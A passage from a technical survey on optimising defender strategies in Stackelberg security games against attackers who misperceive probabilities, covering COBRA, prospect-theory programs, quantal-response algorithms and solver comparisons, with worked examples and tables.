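| Gate C | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.233 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

Karwowski and colleagues favour the local version, arguing that people naturally think of a random strategy as a series of separate choices. They then simplify it by distorting only the last step of each sequence, because multiplying several distorted probabilities would make the defender's optimisation nonlinear. The perceived ratio between gates A and B is four to one under either local version, but the simplification makes gate C look 43% as likely as gate A, instead of 47% when the attacker distorts every step. The perceived probabilities also now add up to 1.075. Karwowski and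 colleagues point out that this total does not matter to an attacker who only ranks options. The change in relative weights does matter, however. Their tests compare algorithms on simulated warehouse games, so the case for local distortion rests on its plausibility, not on observations of attackers.

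## Computing the commitment when the distortion is linear

Flattening is the easiest distortion to build into the defender's optimisation, because the perceived probability is a straight-line function of the true one. In the program for a rational attacker, the constraint 0 ≤ a − U_i^a(x_i) ≤ K(1 − q_i) makes the attacker choose the target with the highest expected utility. For an attacker who flattens, only this constraint changes:

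0 ≤ a − U_i^a(x_i′) ≤ K(1 − q_i), where x_i′ = (1 − α)x_i + αM/n.

The constraint on the defender's payoff, d ≤ U_i^d(x_i) + K(1 − q_i), still uses the true coverage x_i, because the guards cover each target with its true probability whatever the attacker believes.

The attacker's utility is a straight line in perceived coverage, and perceived coverage is a straight line in true coverage, so the new constraint is still linear. Writing it out gives

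U_i^a(x_i′) = (1 − α)U_i^a(x_i) + αU_i^a(M/n).

The last term is constant, so an attacker who flattens behaves exactly like a rational attacker whose payoffs at each target have moved a fraction α of the way towards that target's expected payoff under equal coverage. In the two-target game of the previous section, α = 0.25 changes the attacker's payoffs from 6 and −2 to 5 and −1 at target 1, and from 2 and −2 to 1.5 and −1.5 at target 2. A rational attacker with the new payoffs is indifferent between the targets at x = 0.722, the coverage found earlier for the flattening attacker. As long as α is below 1, the result is an ordinary security game, so any algorithm that assumes a rational attacker can solve it, including the method that solves one linear program per target.

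### COBRA, constraint by constraint

COBRA combines flattening with the tolerance ε. It chooses the defender's coverage against the attacker's most damaging choice among the targets that look to him within ε of the best. Pita and colleagues wrote the program in terms of the probabilities of whole postings and allowed several types of attacker. The version for one type, written in terms of coverage, maximises d subject to the usual limits on x_i and the constraints below.

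Each target has two variables that can only be 0 or 1. Setting h_i = 1 marks the target that looks best to the attacker, and setting q_i = 1 marks a target the attacker might choose. Exactly one h_i equals 1, and

0 ≤ a − U_i^a(x_i′) ≤ K(1 − h_i).

This is the constraint from the start of the section with h_i in place of q_i, and it fixes a at the highest perceived utility. The tolerance enters through

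ε(1 − q_i) ≤ a − U_i^a(x_i′) ≤ ε + K(1 − q_i).

The expression in the middle is the shortfall of target i, meaning how much worse it looks than the best target. If q_i = 0, the left-hand inequality requires a shortfall of at least ε, so the defender cannot ignore a target that comes closer than that. If q_i = 1, the right-hand inequality allows a shortfall of at most ε. A further constraint, h_i ≤ q_i, makes sure that the best target is among those marked. Finally,

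d ≤ U_i^d(x_i) + K(1 − q_i)

now applies to every marked target, so d cannot exceed the defender's worst result among them.

The two-target game shows how α and ε interact. The guaranteed result is the defender's payoff if the attacker makes whichever choice within the tolerance is worst for the defender.

| ε | Coverage of target 1 (α = 0) | Guaranteed result (α = 0) | Coverage of target 1 (α = 0.25) | Guaranteed result (α = 0.25) |
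|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | −0.67 | 0.722 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.646 | −0.83 | 0.694 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.636 | −0.91 | 0.667 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.636 | −0.91 | 0.636 | −0.91 |

A larger tolerance never improves the guaranteed result, because it can only add to the attacker's options. In this game, flattening lets the defender guard target 1 more heavily, while the tolerance makes the defender guard it less, so that it stands out to the attacker as the better target. At α = 0.25 and ε = 0.5 the two effects cancel, and COBRA returns the same commitment as the program for a rational attacker. The general result guarantees that COBRA reaches maximin only when ε exceeds 12 in this game, but without flattening ε = 0.37 is enough.

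In a zero-sum game with α = 0, the tolerance makes no difference. Any target that is slightly worse for the attacker is slightly better for the defender, so the defender's worst case is the attacker's best choice. Flattening can still change the commitment in a zero-sum game.

### The edge of the tolerance

A target with a shortfall of exactly ε satisfies COBRA's constraints whether or not it is marked. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) object that this makes the modelled attacker inconsistent, since ties go against the defender when the shortfall is below ε but in the defender's favour when it is exactly ε. Their own definition excludes responses with a shortfall of exactly ε. They show that including these responses can leave the leader with no best commitment. In their example, the leader wants to play one action as rarely as possible, but never playing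 it adds a harmful response to those the follower might choose.

For any positive ε, though, COBRA and their definition lead to the same commitments. Marking an extra target never raises d, so an optimal solution to COBRA can always leave a target at the edge unmarked.

The edge matters in practice because ε is a guess. In one of the eight-door games that Pita and colleagues designed, COBRA with α = 0 and ε = 2.5 gives doors 2, 6 and 8 just enough coverage to look 2.5 worse to the attacker than the best door. This guarantees the defender −1.09 if ε is right, but an attacker with a slightly larger tolerance might choose door 2, which would give the defender −2.81.

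Gan and colleagues also bound the leader's loss from the tolerance. Let Δ be the largest margin by which the leader can make the follower prefer any given response to all others. If ε is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most a fraction ε/Δ of her payoff range relative to the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. She can achieve this by putting weight ε/Δ on the commitment that gives the intended response its largest margin, and the rest on the equilibrium commitment. In the two-target game with α = 0, Δ is 4 and the defender's payoffs span 8, so the bound is 2ε, while the actual loss is at most 0.67ε.

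### How hard the program is to solve

A leader can quickly compute the best commitment against a single type of rational follower. But Gan and colleagues proved that, for general payoff tables, the best commitment against a follower who may choose any near-best response is NP-hard even to approximate. If the follower has n possible responses, there are up to 2^n possible sets of near-best responses, and the leader's commitment determines which set applies.

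This difficulty doesn't arise in security games where any guard can go anywhere. Suppose the defender fixes a result d to aim for and a value a for the attacker's highest perceived utility, and holds one target exactly at a. Every other target must look no better than a to the attacker, and must either give the defender at least d or look at least ε worse than a. These conditions set a minimum coverage for each target, independent of the others. The defender can add up the minimums, check the total against M, and search over a and d. The general hardness result therefore matters more for games with complicated schedules, such as the air marshals' tours, or with several types of attacker.

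Pita and colleagues timed COBRA on games with three guards, eight or ten doors, and up to eight types of attacker. Without flattening, COBRA took about as long as DOBSS, the program for rational attackers, although they had expected the tolerance to slow it down by doubling the number of whole-number variables. Flattening made COBRA faster. With ten doors and eight types, it typically failed to finish within the 20-minute limit at α = 0.25, but took 327.5 seconds on average at α = 0.75. DOBSS also hit the limit. Pita and colleagues suggest that flattening leaves the solver fewer combinations to explore. This makes sense, because the attacker's choice depends less on the defender's commitment as α rises, and not at all when α = 1.

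### Setting the two parameters

The program does not determine α or ε. Pita and colleagues used ε = 2.5, with payoffs between −10 and 10, because it left three or four of the eight doors in the near-best set, about halfway between the one that DOBSS allows and the eight that maximin allows. They left a more principled way of choosing ε to future work.

The flattening parameter can change the commitment drastically. These are COBRA's coverage probabilities in the same eight-door game, with ε = 2.5.

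| Door | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.654 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.084 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.530 | 0.604 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.311 | 0.084 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.618 | 0.678 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.410 | 0.304 | 0 |

At α = 1, the attacker thinks every door has coverage of 3/8, whatever the defender does. Door 4 then looks best, only doors 1 and 7 come within 2.5 of it, and the defender can post a permanent guard at each of the three. But if the attacker has watched the doors, he will attack door 2, the unguarded door he values most, and the defender will lose 10.

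Pita and colleagues therefore set α to 1 only for an attacker who has seen no patrols, and to 0 for one who knows the exact probabilities. For anything in between, they tried two methods. One started with trial games in which people attacked after seeing no patrols, after seeing n patrols, or with full knowledge of the probabilities. If c_0 is the correlation between the players' expected rewards after n patrols and after none, and c_u is the correlation between their rewards after n patrols and with full knowledge, then

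α = c_0/(c_0 + c_u).

In two of their games, this gave α values of 0.37 and 0.54 after five patrols, and 0.03 and 0.41 after twenty. In the other two games, they simply picked 0.75 for five patrols and 0.25 for twenty. The spread shows that the number of observations only loosely determines α. In follow-up trials with people, values of α near 0 were not the best setting in three of the four games, even for fully informed attackers.

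A Bayesian model would derive the flattening from the number of observations. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, consider an attacker who begins with a prior over the defender's mixed strategies and updates it after seeing τ postings. If the prior is uniform and there are N possible postings, an attacker who has seen a posting o times believes that its probability is

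(o + 1)/(N + τ).

On average, o is τ times the true probability, so the average belief is the true probability flattened with α = N/(N + τ). With 56 postings, α is 0.92 after five observations and 0.74 after twenty, and it falls to 0.25 only after 168. These values are far higher than those Pita and colleagues used. An attacker who starts with a uniform prior over all mixtures of 56 postings learns very slowly, and a real attacker who kept track of doors instead of postings would learn faster.

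The Bayesian attacker's belief varies around this average depending on which postings came up, so the attacker's choice of target is random from the defender's point of view. The defender's commitment affects the probability of every possible record of observations, so the exact optimisation is no longer linear or even convex.

An and colleagues also found that longer surveillance can help the defender. In their example, one guard protects two targets worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker, the game is zero-sum, and a failed attack is worth nothing to either side. The defender's best result is −0.497 if the attacker watches once and −0.469 if the attacker watches twice. An attacker who watches twice may see each target guarded once and will then attack the slightly more valuable one, so the defender gains by guarding that target more. Flattening cannot reproduce this effect, because lowering the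 attacker's α in the same game never makes the defender better off.

### Games with several moves

A patrol often consists of several moves, and the number of complete plans grows very quickly with its length, so many solvers work with sequences of moves instead. For each sequence σ of the defender's moves, the variable r(σ) is the probability of playing σ, which is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The empty sequence has probability 1, and each r(σ) must equal the sum of r over the sequences that extend σ by one move. The attacker's expected payoff is a weighted sum of these variables, so the problem with a rational attacker is still a MILP.

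Flattening each move separately breaks the linearity. Suppose σ consists of move a, with probability q_a and m_1 options to choose from, followed by move b, with probability q_b and m_2 options. Its perceived probability is

((1 − α)q_a + α/m_1)((1 − α)q_b + α/m_2).

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The constant, the term in q_a, which is r(a), and the term in q_a q_b, which is r(ab), can all appear in a linear program. The fourth term contains q_b alone, which is r(ab)/r(a), a ratio of two variables that no linear constraint can express.

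Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2023), in *Sequential Stackelberg Games with bounded rationality*, replace the product with a linear expression that flattens only the last move:

p″(σ) = (1 − α)r(σ) + (α/m)r(σ⁻).

Here σ⁻ is the sequence without its last move, and m is the number of options at that move. The term p″(σ) replaces r(σ) wherever the attacker's expected payoff appears, but not in the defender's own payoff.

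The modified constraints in the 2023 paper omit the factor 1 − α, which the short conference paper by Karwowski and colleagues includes. Without this factor, the program still ranks the attacker's options consistently, but it models an attacker with a flattening of α/(1 + α) instead of α. Setting α to 0.5, for example, would have the effect of setting it to 0.33.

### Two moves in a building

An example with two moves shows how the two versions can lead to different commitments. A building has two wings and two floors, with one room on each floor of each wing. A single guard chooses a wing and then a floor, and stays in that room. The attacker picks one room.

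| Room | Defender, guard present | Defender, no guard | Attacker, guard present | Attacker, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either left room | 4 | −4 | −3 | 5 |
| Either right room | 2 | −6 | −5 | 3 |

Rooms in the same wing have the same payoffs, so the guard does best to choose each floor with equal probability. The only remaining decision is p, the probability that the guard chooses the left wing. Each left room has coverage p/2 and is worth 5 − 4p to a rational attacker. Each right room has coverage (1 − p)/2 and is worth 4p − 1. These values are equal at p = 0.75. The defender much prefers an attack in the left wing, which gives the defender −1.00 at this p.

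Now suppose the attacker flattens the probabilities at every move, with α = 0.25. The choice of floor is already even, so flattening doesn't affect it. The attacker sees the left wing's probability p as 0.75p + 0.125, which equals 0.75 when p = 0.833. The defender can therefore guard the left wing more, for a payoff of −0.67.

If the attacker flattens only the last move, nothing changes from the rational case, and the best commitment is still p = 0.75. The last move is the choice of floor, which is already even, so flattening has no effect on it. The attacker sees the choice of wing correctly.

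Now suppose the guard chooses the floor first and then the wing, with the same probabilities. Every room has the same coverage as before, and an attacker who flattens every move still perceives it the same way. But an attacker who flattens only the last move now misreads the choice of wing, and the best commitment becomes p = 0.833.

| Order of moves | Attacker flattens | Best p | Defender's result |
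|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, then floor | Every move | 0.833 | −0.67 |
| Wing, then floor | Last move only | 0.750 | −1.00 |
| Floor, then wing | Every move | 0.833 | −0.67 |
| Floor, then wing | Last move only | 0.833 | −0.67 |

When the guard chooses the wing first, using the substitute is the safer mistake. Against an attacker who actually flattens every move, the defender gets −1.00, which is 0.33 less than it could get. The opposite mistake is much worse, because if the defender sets p to 0.833 and the attacker misreads only the last move, the attacker goes to the right wing and the defender gets −5.33.

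### What the substitute gives up

The substitute makes a different psychological claim, that an attacker perceives every probability in a long patrol correctly except the last. There is no obvious reason why people would do this, and Karwowski and colleagues justify the substitute on computational grounds. They note that it stays close to the full version when α is small, but they used α = 0.5 in their tests. For a sequence of five moves, each chosen from two options with probability 0.8, the true probability is 0.33. Flattening every move with α = 0.5 reduces it to 0.12, while flattening only the last reduces it to 0.27.

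Karwowski and colleagues also say that the substitute's values do not add up to one, but that is true only when some sequences end earlier than others. In the building, every sequence has two moves, so the values add up to one. In the earlier example of the patrol and three gates, the total was 1.075 because the patrol reached gate C after a single move. If the modeller adds a forced second move, in which the patrol walks on to gate C, the perceived probability of gate C falls from 0.275 to its true value of 0.20, and the total becomes 1. Under full flattening, the forced move changes nothing. A total other than one is harmless in itself, but the substitute makes the attacker's perception depend on whether the modeller writes down moves that involve no choice.

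### Tests against tree search and evolution

Karwowski and colleagues put the substitute into three existing solvers based on linear programming. The first is exact and solves a single large mixed-integer linear program (MILP). The second is also exact. It starts with a relaxed problem in which a mediator recommends moves to both players, then repeatedly tightens and re-solves it until the attacker has one definite plan. The third is approximate and saves time by replacing parts of the game tree with simpler ones.

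They compared these with two methods that don't need linear constraints. The tree-search method samples a plan for the attacker, adjusts the defender's strategy until that plan is the attacker's best response and the defender's payoff is as high as possible, and then samples another plan. The evolutionary method keeps a population of 30 mixed strategies. It combines pairs of them, makes random changes to their moves, and favours those that give the defender the highest payoff against the attacker's best response. Both methods use the distortion only to compute that best response, so it can take any form. The modeller still has to specify it, unlike in evolutionary methods that learn the attacker's behaviour.

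Most of the test games were set in a warehouse on a four-by-four grid, where one guard and one intruder move from room to room for three to seven rounds. The players' payoffs were nearly opposed in 125 of these games and more varied in another 125. A third set of games had two patrol units searching for an intruder who leaves traces. The researchers grouped the games by the size of the game tree, from about a thousand nodes to about ten million, and allowed 200 hours per run. The table shows how many of the largest games each method solved, first for a rational attacker and then for one who flattens the defender's probabilities.

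| Method | Warehouse (23 games) | Warehouse, varied payoffs (22 games) | Search (30 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single MILP | 3, then 11 | 7, then 6 | 0, then 0 |
| Repeated relaxation | 2, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Folded game tree | 21, then 15 | 18, then 5 | 0, then 0 |
| Tree search | 23, then 23 | 22, then 22 | 30, then 30 |
| Evolutionary | 23, then 23 | 22, then 22 | 30, then 30 |

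Adding flattening made the single MILP slightly faster in the warehouse games, much as it had sped up COBRA, but it made the repeated relaxation more than ten times slower. The evolutionary method ran at about the same speed with or without flattening and was the fastest overall except on some small games. Tree search was the slowest on small games but scaled better. Tree search and the evolutionary method needed only 8 GB of memory, while the solvers based on linear programming ran out on the largest games even with 256 GB.

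How the methods rank by the defender's payoff depends on the simulated attacker. *Anchoring Theory in Sequential Stackelberg Games* used the linear substitute in every method. The exact solvers earned the defender the most on the games they could finish, with tree search and the evolutionary method slightly behind. In the 2023 paper, the simulated attacker flattened every move. Tree search then came first and the evolutionary method second, both ahead of the exact solvers, which had found the best answer to a slightly different problem. The exact solvers still did better than the commitment computed for a rational attacker. The folded game tree did worse than that commitment, but probably not because of the flattening, since it also does poorly against a rational attacker.

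The evolutionary method is less reliable on large games. In the earlier tests, its results on two of them had a standard deviation of nearly 0.26 over ten runs, in games where the defender could lose at most 0.67 from a successful attack. Its best runs were within 0.01 of tree search's best on average, so a defender with enough time could run it several times and keep the best result.

Both sets of tests assume that the attacker flattens the defender's probabilities, either at every move or only at the last. When Karwowski and colleagues had students play the attacker, commitments based on these two versions of the assumption did almost equally well, and the trial was too small to show that either was better than the commitment for a rational attacker.

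## Computing the commitment when the weighting is curved

Under flattening, the attacker's perceived utility remains a straight line in the true coverage. A weighting curve bends that line. It enters the defender's program in the same place, the constraint that makes the attacker choose the target that looks best:

0 ≤ a − [w(x_i)V(P_i^a) + w(1 − x_i)V(R_i^a)] ≤ K(1 − q_i).

The constraint on the defender's payoff still uses the true coverage x_i. *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) applies prospect theory only to the attacker, on the grounds that software recommends the defender's strategy. All the difficulty comes from the weighting function w, because the values V(P_i^a) and V(R_i^a) don't depend on coverage and the defender can compute them in advance.

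In the two-target game, target 1 gives the attacker 6 if unguarded and −2 if guarded. As in the earlier examples, the attacker's values are linear and γ is 0.64.

| Increase in coverage | Fall in expected utility | Fall in prospect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.80 | 1.61 |

The curved weighting makes the defender's problem non-convex, so the average of two acceptable commitments may be unacceptable. Suppose the defender wants the attacker to choose target 2. Coverage of 0.45 at target 1 and none at target 2 achieves this, with the guard off duty the rest of the time. So does coverage of 0.72 and 0.20. But halfway between them, at 0.585 and 0.10, target 1 has a prospect of 1.36 and target 2 only 1.11, so the attacker chooses target 1. This can't happen with a rational attacker, because both utilities are linear in coverage, as linear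 programming requires.

### BRPT: five straight pieces

Yang and colleagues handle the curved weighting with BRPT (Best Response to Prospect Theory), which takes the program for a rational attacker and replaces expected utilities with prospects. To make the program solvable, they replace the curve with five straight segments, which turns it into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

The segments meet at cut points c_0 = 0, c_1, …, c_5 = 1, and segment k has slope b_k. Yang and colleagues keep the piecewise-linear approximation within 0.03 of the true curve everywhere. The following cut points are one way to do that for γ = 0.64.

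| Segment | From | To | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1 | 4.63 |

The program then splits each x_i into five parts, x_i1 to x_i5, each no longer than its segment. It splits 1 − x_i the same way, and all ten parts must add up to 1. The weighted coverage is the sum of b_k·x_ik, which is linear. For example, coverage of 0.6 fills the first segment (0.05) and the second (0.20) and puts the remaining 0.35 in the third. Its weight is 0.51, compared with 0.49 on the true curve.

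This works only if the segments fill in order, and nothing so far requires that. The solver maximizes d, and it can reach a higher d by giving coverage a low weight and the chance of success a high one. It could put 0.55 of the coverage in the flat third segment and 0.05 in the second, which gives a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.51. It could also put the 0.4 chance of success in the steepest segments, which gives 0.62 instead of 0.39. The solution would then show the defender guarding a target heavily without deterring the attacker.

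To prevent this, BRPT adds a variable z_ik, equal to 0 or 1, for each of the first four segments, with two constraints:

z_ik(c_k − c_(k−1)) ≤ x_ik and x_i(k+1) ≤ z_ik.

The first constraint forces segment k to be full when z_ik = 1, and the second keeps the next segment empty when z_ik = 0, so coverage can enter a segment only after filling the one before it. The parts of 1 − x_i need four more binary variables. Together with the four z_ik and q_i, that makes nine per target. A game with eight gates therefore needs 72 binary variables, compared with eight in the program for a rational attacker.

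An error of 0.03 in the weights can produce a larger error in the prospect. With Tversky and Kahneman's value function, a target with payoffs of 10 and −10 has values of 7.6 and −17.1, so its prospect could be off by up to 0.74. The best commitment usually leaves the attacker indifferent between two targets, so even a small error can change which one he attacks. In the two-target game, the approximation using the segments in the table gives a coverage of 0.742 for target 1, while the exact curve gives 0.747. The attacker still chooses target 1, and the error lowers the defender's expected payoff by only 0.04. An error of the same size in the other direction would send the attacker to target 2 and leave the defender with −1.26 instead of −0.02. More segments reduce the error but add more whole-number variables.

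### RPT: allowing for near-misses

Yang and colleagues' second program, Robust-PT (RPT), protects the defender against attackers who may not pick the target with the highest prospect. It uses COBRA's tolerance ε to guard against the most damaging choice among all targets whose prospect is within ε of the best. Its constraints are COBRA's with prospects in place of perceived utilities, and it keeps the five-segment approximation.

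In the two-target game, RPT gives the following commitments against the inverse-S attacker, calculated from the exact curve.

| ε | Coverage of target 1 | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.747 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.715 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.681 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 0.636 | −0.91 |

The commitment reaches maximin once ε is about 0.82, compared with 0.37 for COBRA without distortion. The inverse-S attacker prefers target 1 more strongly at any given coverage in this range, so the defender can allow for bigger mistakes before giving up on steering the attack.

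With a curved value function, ε doesn't mean the same thing in RPT as in COBRA, because RPT measures it in units of prospect. Under Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, raising a reward from 9 to 10 adds 0.67 to its value, while deepening a penalty from −9 to −10 subtracts 1.51. A tolerance of 2.5 therefore allows a larger misjudgement of rewards than of penalties, and using COBRA's value of ε in RPT doesn't give the same degree of caution. In experiments with people, neither BRPT nor RPT did as well as the best models of noisy choice.

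### When the curve is harmless

Many security games don't require these methods, because a simple search can solve the problem to any desired accuracy even though it is non-convex. This result assumes that any guard can cover any target, that the weighting function rises continuously from 0 to 1, and that the attacker counts capture as a loss and success as a gain.

As a target's coverage x_i rises, the weight w(x_i) rises and multiplies a negative number, while the weight w(1 − x_i) falls and multiplies a positive one. Both terms therefore fall, so the target's prospect decreases strictly from V(R_i^a) to V(P_i^a), even when the weighting is curved. For any level a between those two values, exactly one coverage gives the target a prospect of a, and this is the minimum coverage needed to make the target look no better than a.

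To find the best way of attracting an attack to target t, the defender can proceed as follows.

1. Guess a coverage y for target t and compute its prospect, a.
2. For every other target, find the minimum coverage that makes it look no better than a. If it already looks no better when unguarded, the minimum is zero. If it looks better even when always guarded, the guess fails.
3. Add these minimums to y. If the total is no more than M, then y is achievable and the defender tries a higher guess. Otherwise the defender tries a lower one.

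A higher y makes target t less attractive, so the other targets need more coverage too. Total coverage therefore rises with y, and the defender can find the highest achievable y by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Step 2 can also use bisection, since each prospect falls as coverage rises. The defender repeats the search for every candidate target and keeps the one with the highest payoff. Using 20 halvings at each stage fixes each coverage to within a millionth. With eight targets, this takes about 22,400 evaluations of the prospect formula, which is trivial for a computer.

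In the two-target game, with target 1 as the candidate, the first guess, y = 0.5, requires coverage of only 0.01 at target 2, for a total of 0.51. The next guess, 0.75, requires 0.26 at target 2, and the total of 1.01 is slightly more than one guard can provide. At 0.625 the total is only 0.71, so the answer is between 0.625 and 0.75, and the search converges to 0.747.

The argument does not depend on the inverse-S shape, so it also works for S-shaped curves and for separate curves for gains and losses. It also covers RPT if the defender searches over both a and d, as in the COBRA search described earlier.

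The assumption about gains and losses matters. Suppose an attacker who wants publicity values success at 2 and capture at 1.5. With γ = 0.64, the weighted sum that BRPT uses would give this target a prospect of 1.47 at coverage of 0.95 and 1.50 at coverage of 1. Adding guards makes the target more attractive, so the minimum coverage may no longer be unique and the search can fail. This problem doesn't arise in either the 1979 or the cumulative version of prospect theory, because the two weights add up to 1 when both outcomes are gains. More weight on the worse outcome therefore always lowers the prospect.

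*Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) uses a similar bisection argument. The attacker reads the probabilities correctly but values outcomes through an unknown risk-averse function, and the defender prepares for every such function. The paper's first formulation was a non-convex program that took about 15 minutes to solve with three targets. Its algorithm, BeRRA, instead finds the fewest guards needed to achieve a given payoff r and bisects on r. BeRRA solved games with 50 targets in about two minutes. The proofs require only that the value function increase with the payoff, so the algorithm also handles risk-seeking attackers, but they do not cover curved probability weighting.

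Qian and colleagues also proved that the defender can ignore risk attitudes in a zero-sum game, because the robust strategy is then maximin. The theorem holds because the defender must prepare for a class of attackers that includes the risk-neutral one, so it does not extend to an attacker whose weighting curve is known. For example, changing the defender's reward at target 2 from 1 to 2 makes the two-target game zero-sum. The maximin strategy is then to cover target 1 with probability 0.667, which gives the defender −0.67. Against an attacker known to have the inverse-S curve, the defender can get −0.02 by raising that coverage to 0.747.

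### Schedules, types and general games

The third step of the search fails when guards follow patrol routes. If an air marshal's tour covers two flights together, the defender can't set their coverages separately, so adding up minimums no longer shows whether a commitment is possible. Once the defender fixes a, though, the requirements are still lower limits on the coverage of the other targets and an upper limit on target t. A linear program can check these against the available tours and find the highest coverage for t. If guards can always skip a target, the defender can then bisect on a as before. The number of possible tours makes the problem hard, but it is just as much of an obstacle with a rational attacker, and the curved weighting adds only a search over one number.

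Several types of attacker make the problem harder, because the defender has to consider combinations of their choices. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) analyses commitments one profile at a time, where a profile lists an action for every type. With eight targets and three types, there are 512 profiles. Each profile leads to a linear program if the attackers are rational, but with curved weighting each type has its own level a, and the defender must search over all of these levels together. BRPT is easier to extend to several types, because each type can have its own q variables, as in DOBSS, and types with the same curve can share the segments.

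The bisection fails altogether in general matrix games if the curve applies to the leader's pure strategies. The follower's prospect from action j is then a sum over those strategies,

Σ_s w(p_s)V(u_sj),

where p_s is the probability of the leader's strategy s and u_sj is the follower's payoff from the pair. This depends on all the leader's probabilities at once. Raising one lowers others, and the net effect on the prospect depends on where each probability lies on the curve. No single coverage exists for the defender to solve for. A program with segments can still approximate each w(p_s), but the number of ordering variables now grows with the number of pure strategies. An attacker who reweights the 56 postings of three guards at eight gates would require 224 of them.

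### Curved weighting with noisy choice

If the attacker sometimes picks a target that doesn't look best, the defender has to maximise an average over all targets:

Σ_i q_i(x)U_i^d(x_i), with q_i(x) proportional to exp(λ·prospect(i)).

Noise in the attacker's choice removes the sudden drop at the tie. With λ = 0.76 and the inverse-S curve, the defender's best coverage in the two-target game is about 0.765, slightly above the tie at 0.747, and the expected result is −0.63. Moving to 0.72 or 0.80 lowers the expected result by less than 0.04, so knowing the curve precisely is much less valuable against a noisy attacker.

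This average can have several peaks, which makes it hard to maximize. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) gives a zero-sum example in which the leader has only two actions and the follower four, yet the leader's payoff has three peaks, two of them equally high. A method that makes small improvements until none remain may stop at the lowest peak.

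Yang and colleagues' algorithm, BRQR (Best Response to Quantal Response), runs a standard local optimiser from 300 random starting points and keeps the best result, so it may miss the global optimum. They wrote it for attackers who compute expected utilities, but local search only has to evaluate the defender's payoff, so prospects can replace the utilities without changing the method. They also tried a cruder departure from expected utility, inspired by a theory in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank. In this model, attackers give a fixed bonus to the target with the least coverage. The defender's payoff jumps when the least-covered target changes, so the algorithm assumes each target in turn has the least coverage, runs the local search under that assumption, and takes the best answer.

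Yang (2014), in *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced local search with methods that have guarantees. The first step removes the fraction hidden in the choice probabilities. Let f_i(x_i) be the attractiveness of target i, so that q_i is f_i divided by the sum of all the f's. The defender can achieve an average payoff of at least r exactly when some commitment satisfies

Σ_i f_i(x_i)(U_i^d(x_i) − r) ≥ 0.

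Each term now depends on the coverage of a single target. The defender tests whether a payoff of r is achievable, raises r if it is and lowers r if it isn't, and repeats this to approach the best achievable payoff.

Testing a value of r still means maximising a non-convex sum. For undistorted attackers, Yang's algorithm GOSAQ makes the problem convex by replacing x_i with y_i = exp(−λ(R_i^a − P_i^a)x_i). When any guard can go to any target, this finds a solution within any chosen tolerance in polynomial time. The substitution requires the logarithm of attractiveness to be linear in coverage, and it is not linear when the weighting is curved.

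PASAQ is the alternative that still works when the weighting is curved. For each target, it approximates f_i(x_i) and x_i·f_i(x_i) with straight segments, using ordering variables like those in BRPT, and it solves a MILP for each value of r. Yang proved that its error shrinks in proportion to the width of the segments and the tolerance of the search over r. The generalised version, G-PASAQ, accepts any attractiveness function that is never negative and falls as coverage rises. The exponential of λ times the prospect qualifies, by the same argument that justified the bisection. SUQR with a curved w(x_i) also qualifies, provided the weight on coverage is negative.

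Yang uses segments of equal width, which suit the smooth exponentials that arise when attackers choose noisily but perceive probabilities correctly. But Tversky-Kahneman inverse-S curves are infinitely steep at 0 and 1. With γ = 0.64, ten equal segments miss the curve by up to 0.06, twice the error of the five uneven segments above. A defender using G-PASAQ with curved weighting should therefore place more cut points near the ends.

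Yang compared the algorithms on random games with undistorted attackers and λ = 0.76. BRQR's solutions got worse as the number of targets grew, and raising the number of starting points from 20 to 100 barely helped. PASAQ with more than ten segments nearly matched GOSAQ. When Yang restricted the possible assignments of guards, GOSAQ lost its guarantee and slowed down exponentially, while PASAQ solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 assignments in under four minutes. But PASAQ has to list every assignment, which can't be done for games like the full air marshal problem. For those games Yang developed BLADE, which starts from a looser description of the possible coverages and adds constraints only when a proposed solution is impossible.

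Without scheduling constraints, the separate terms also allow the defender to use ordinary dynamic programming instead of a MILP. The defender divides coverage into small steps, say of 0.01, and works through the targets one by one, recording the best sum obtainable for each amount of coverage used so far. The computation grows in proportion to the number of targets, whatever the shape of the curve. Combining a curve with noise is therefore manageable in the basic security game, and the serious obstacles again come from patrol structure.

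### Attackers who move

When players make several moves, noisy choice alone makes the problem hard. In *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*, Černý, Lisý and colleagues proved that finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard when the follower chooses noisily at every decision point. Milec and colleagues showed that this is true even in some zero-sum games. The algorithm Černý and colleagues propose combines the search over r used in PASAQ with a piecewise-linear approximation whose error they bound. In their tests, it took 3.5 hours to solve games that a general-purpose optimiser had not finished after three days. Their framework leaves open how the follower evaluates an action, and they mention prospect theory as one possibility, but their linear program assumes a follower who computes expected utilities.

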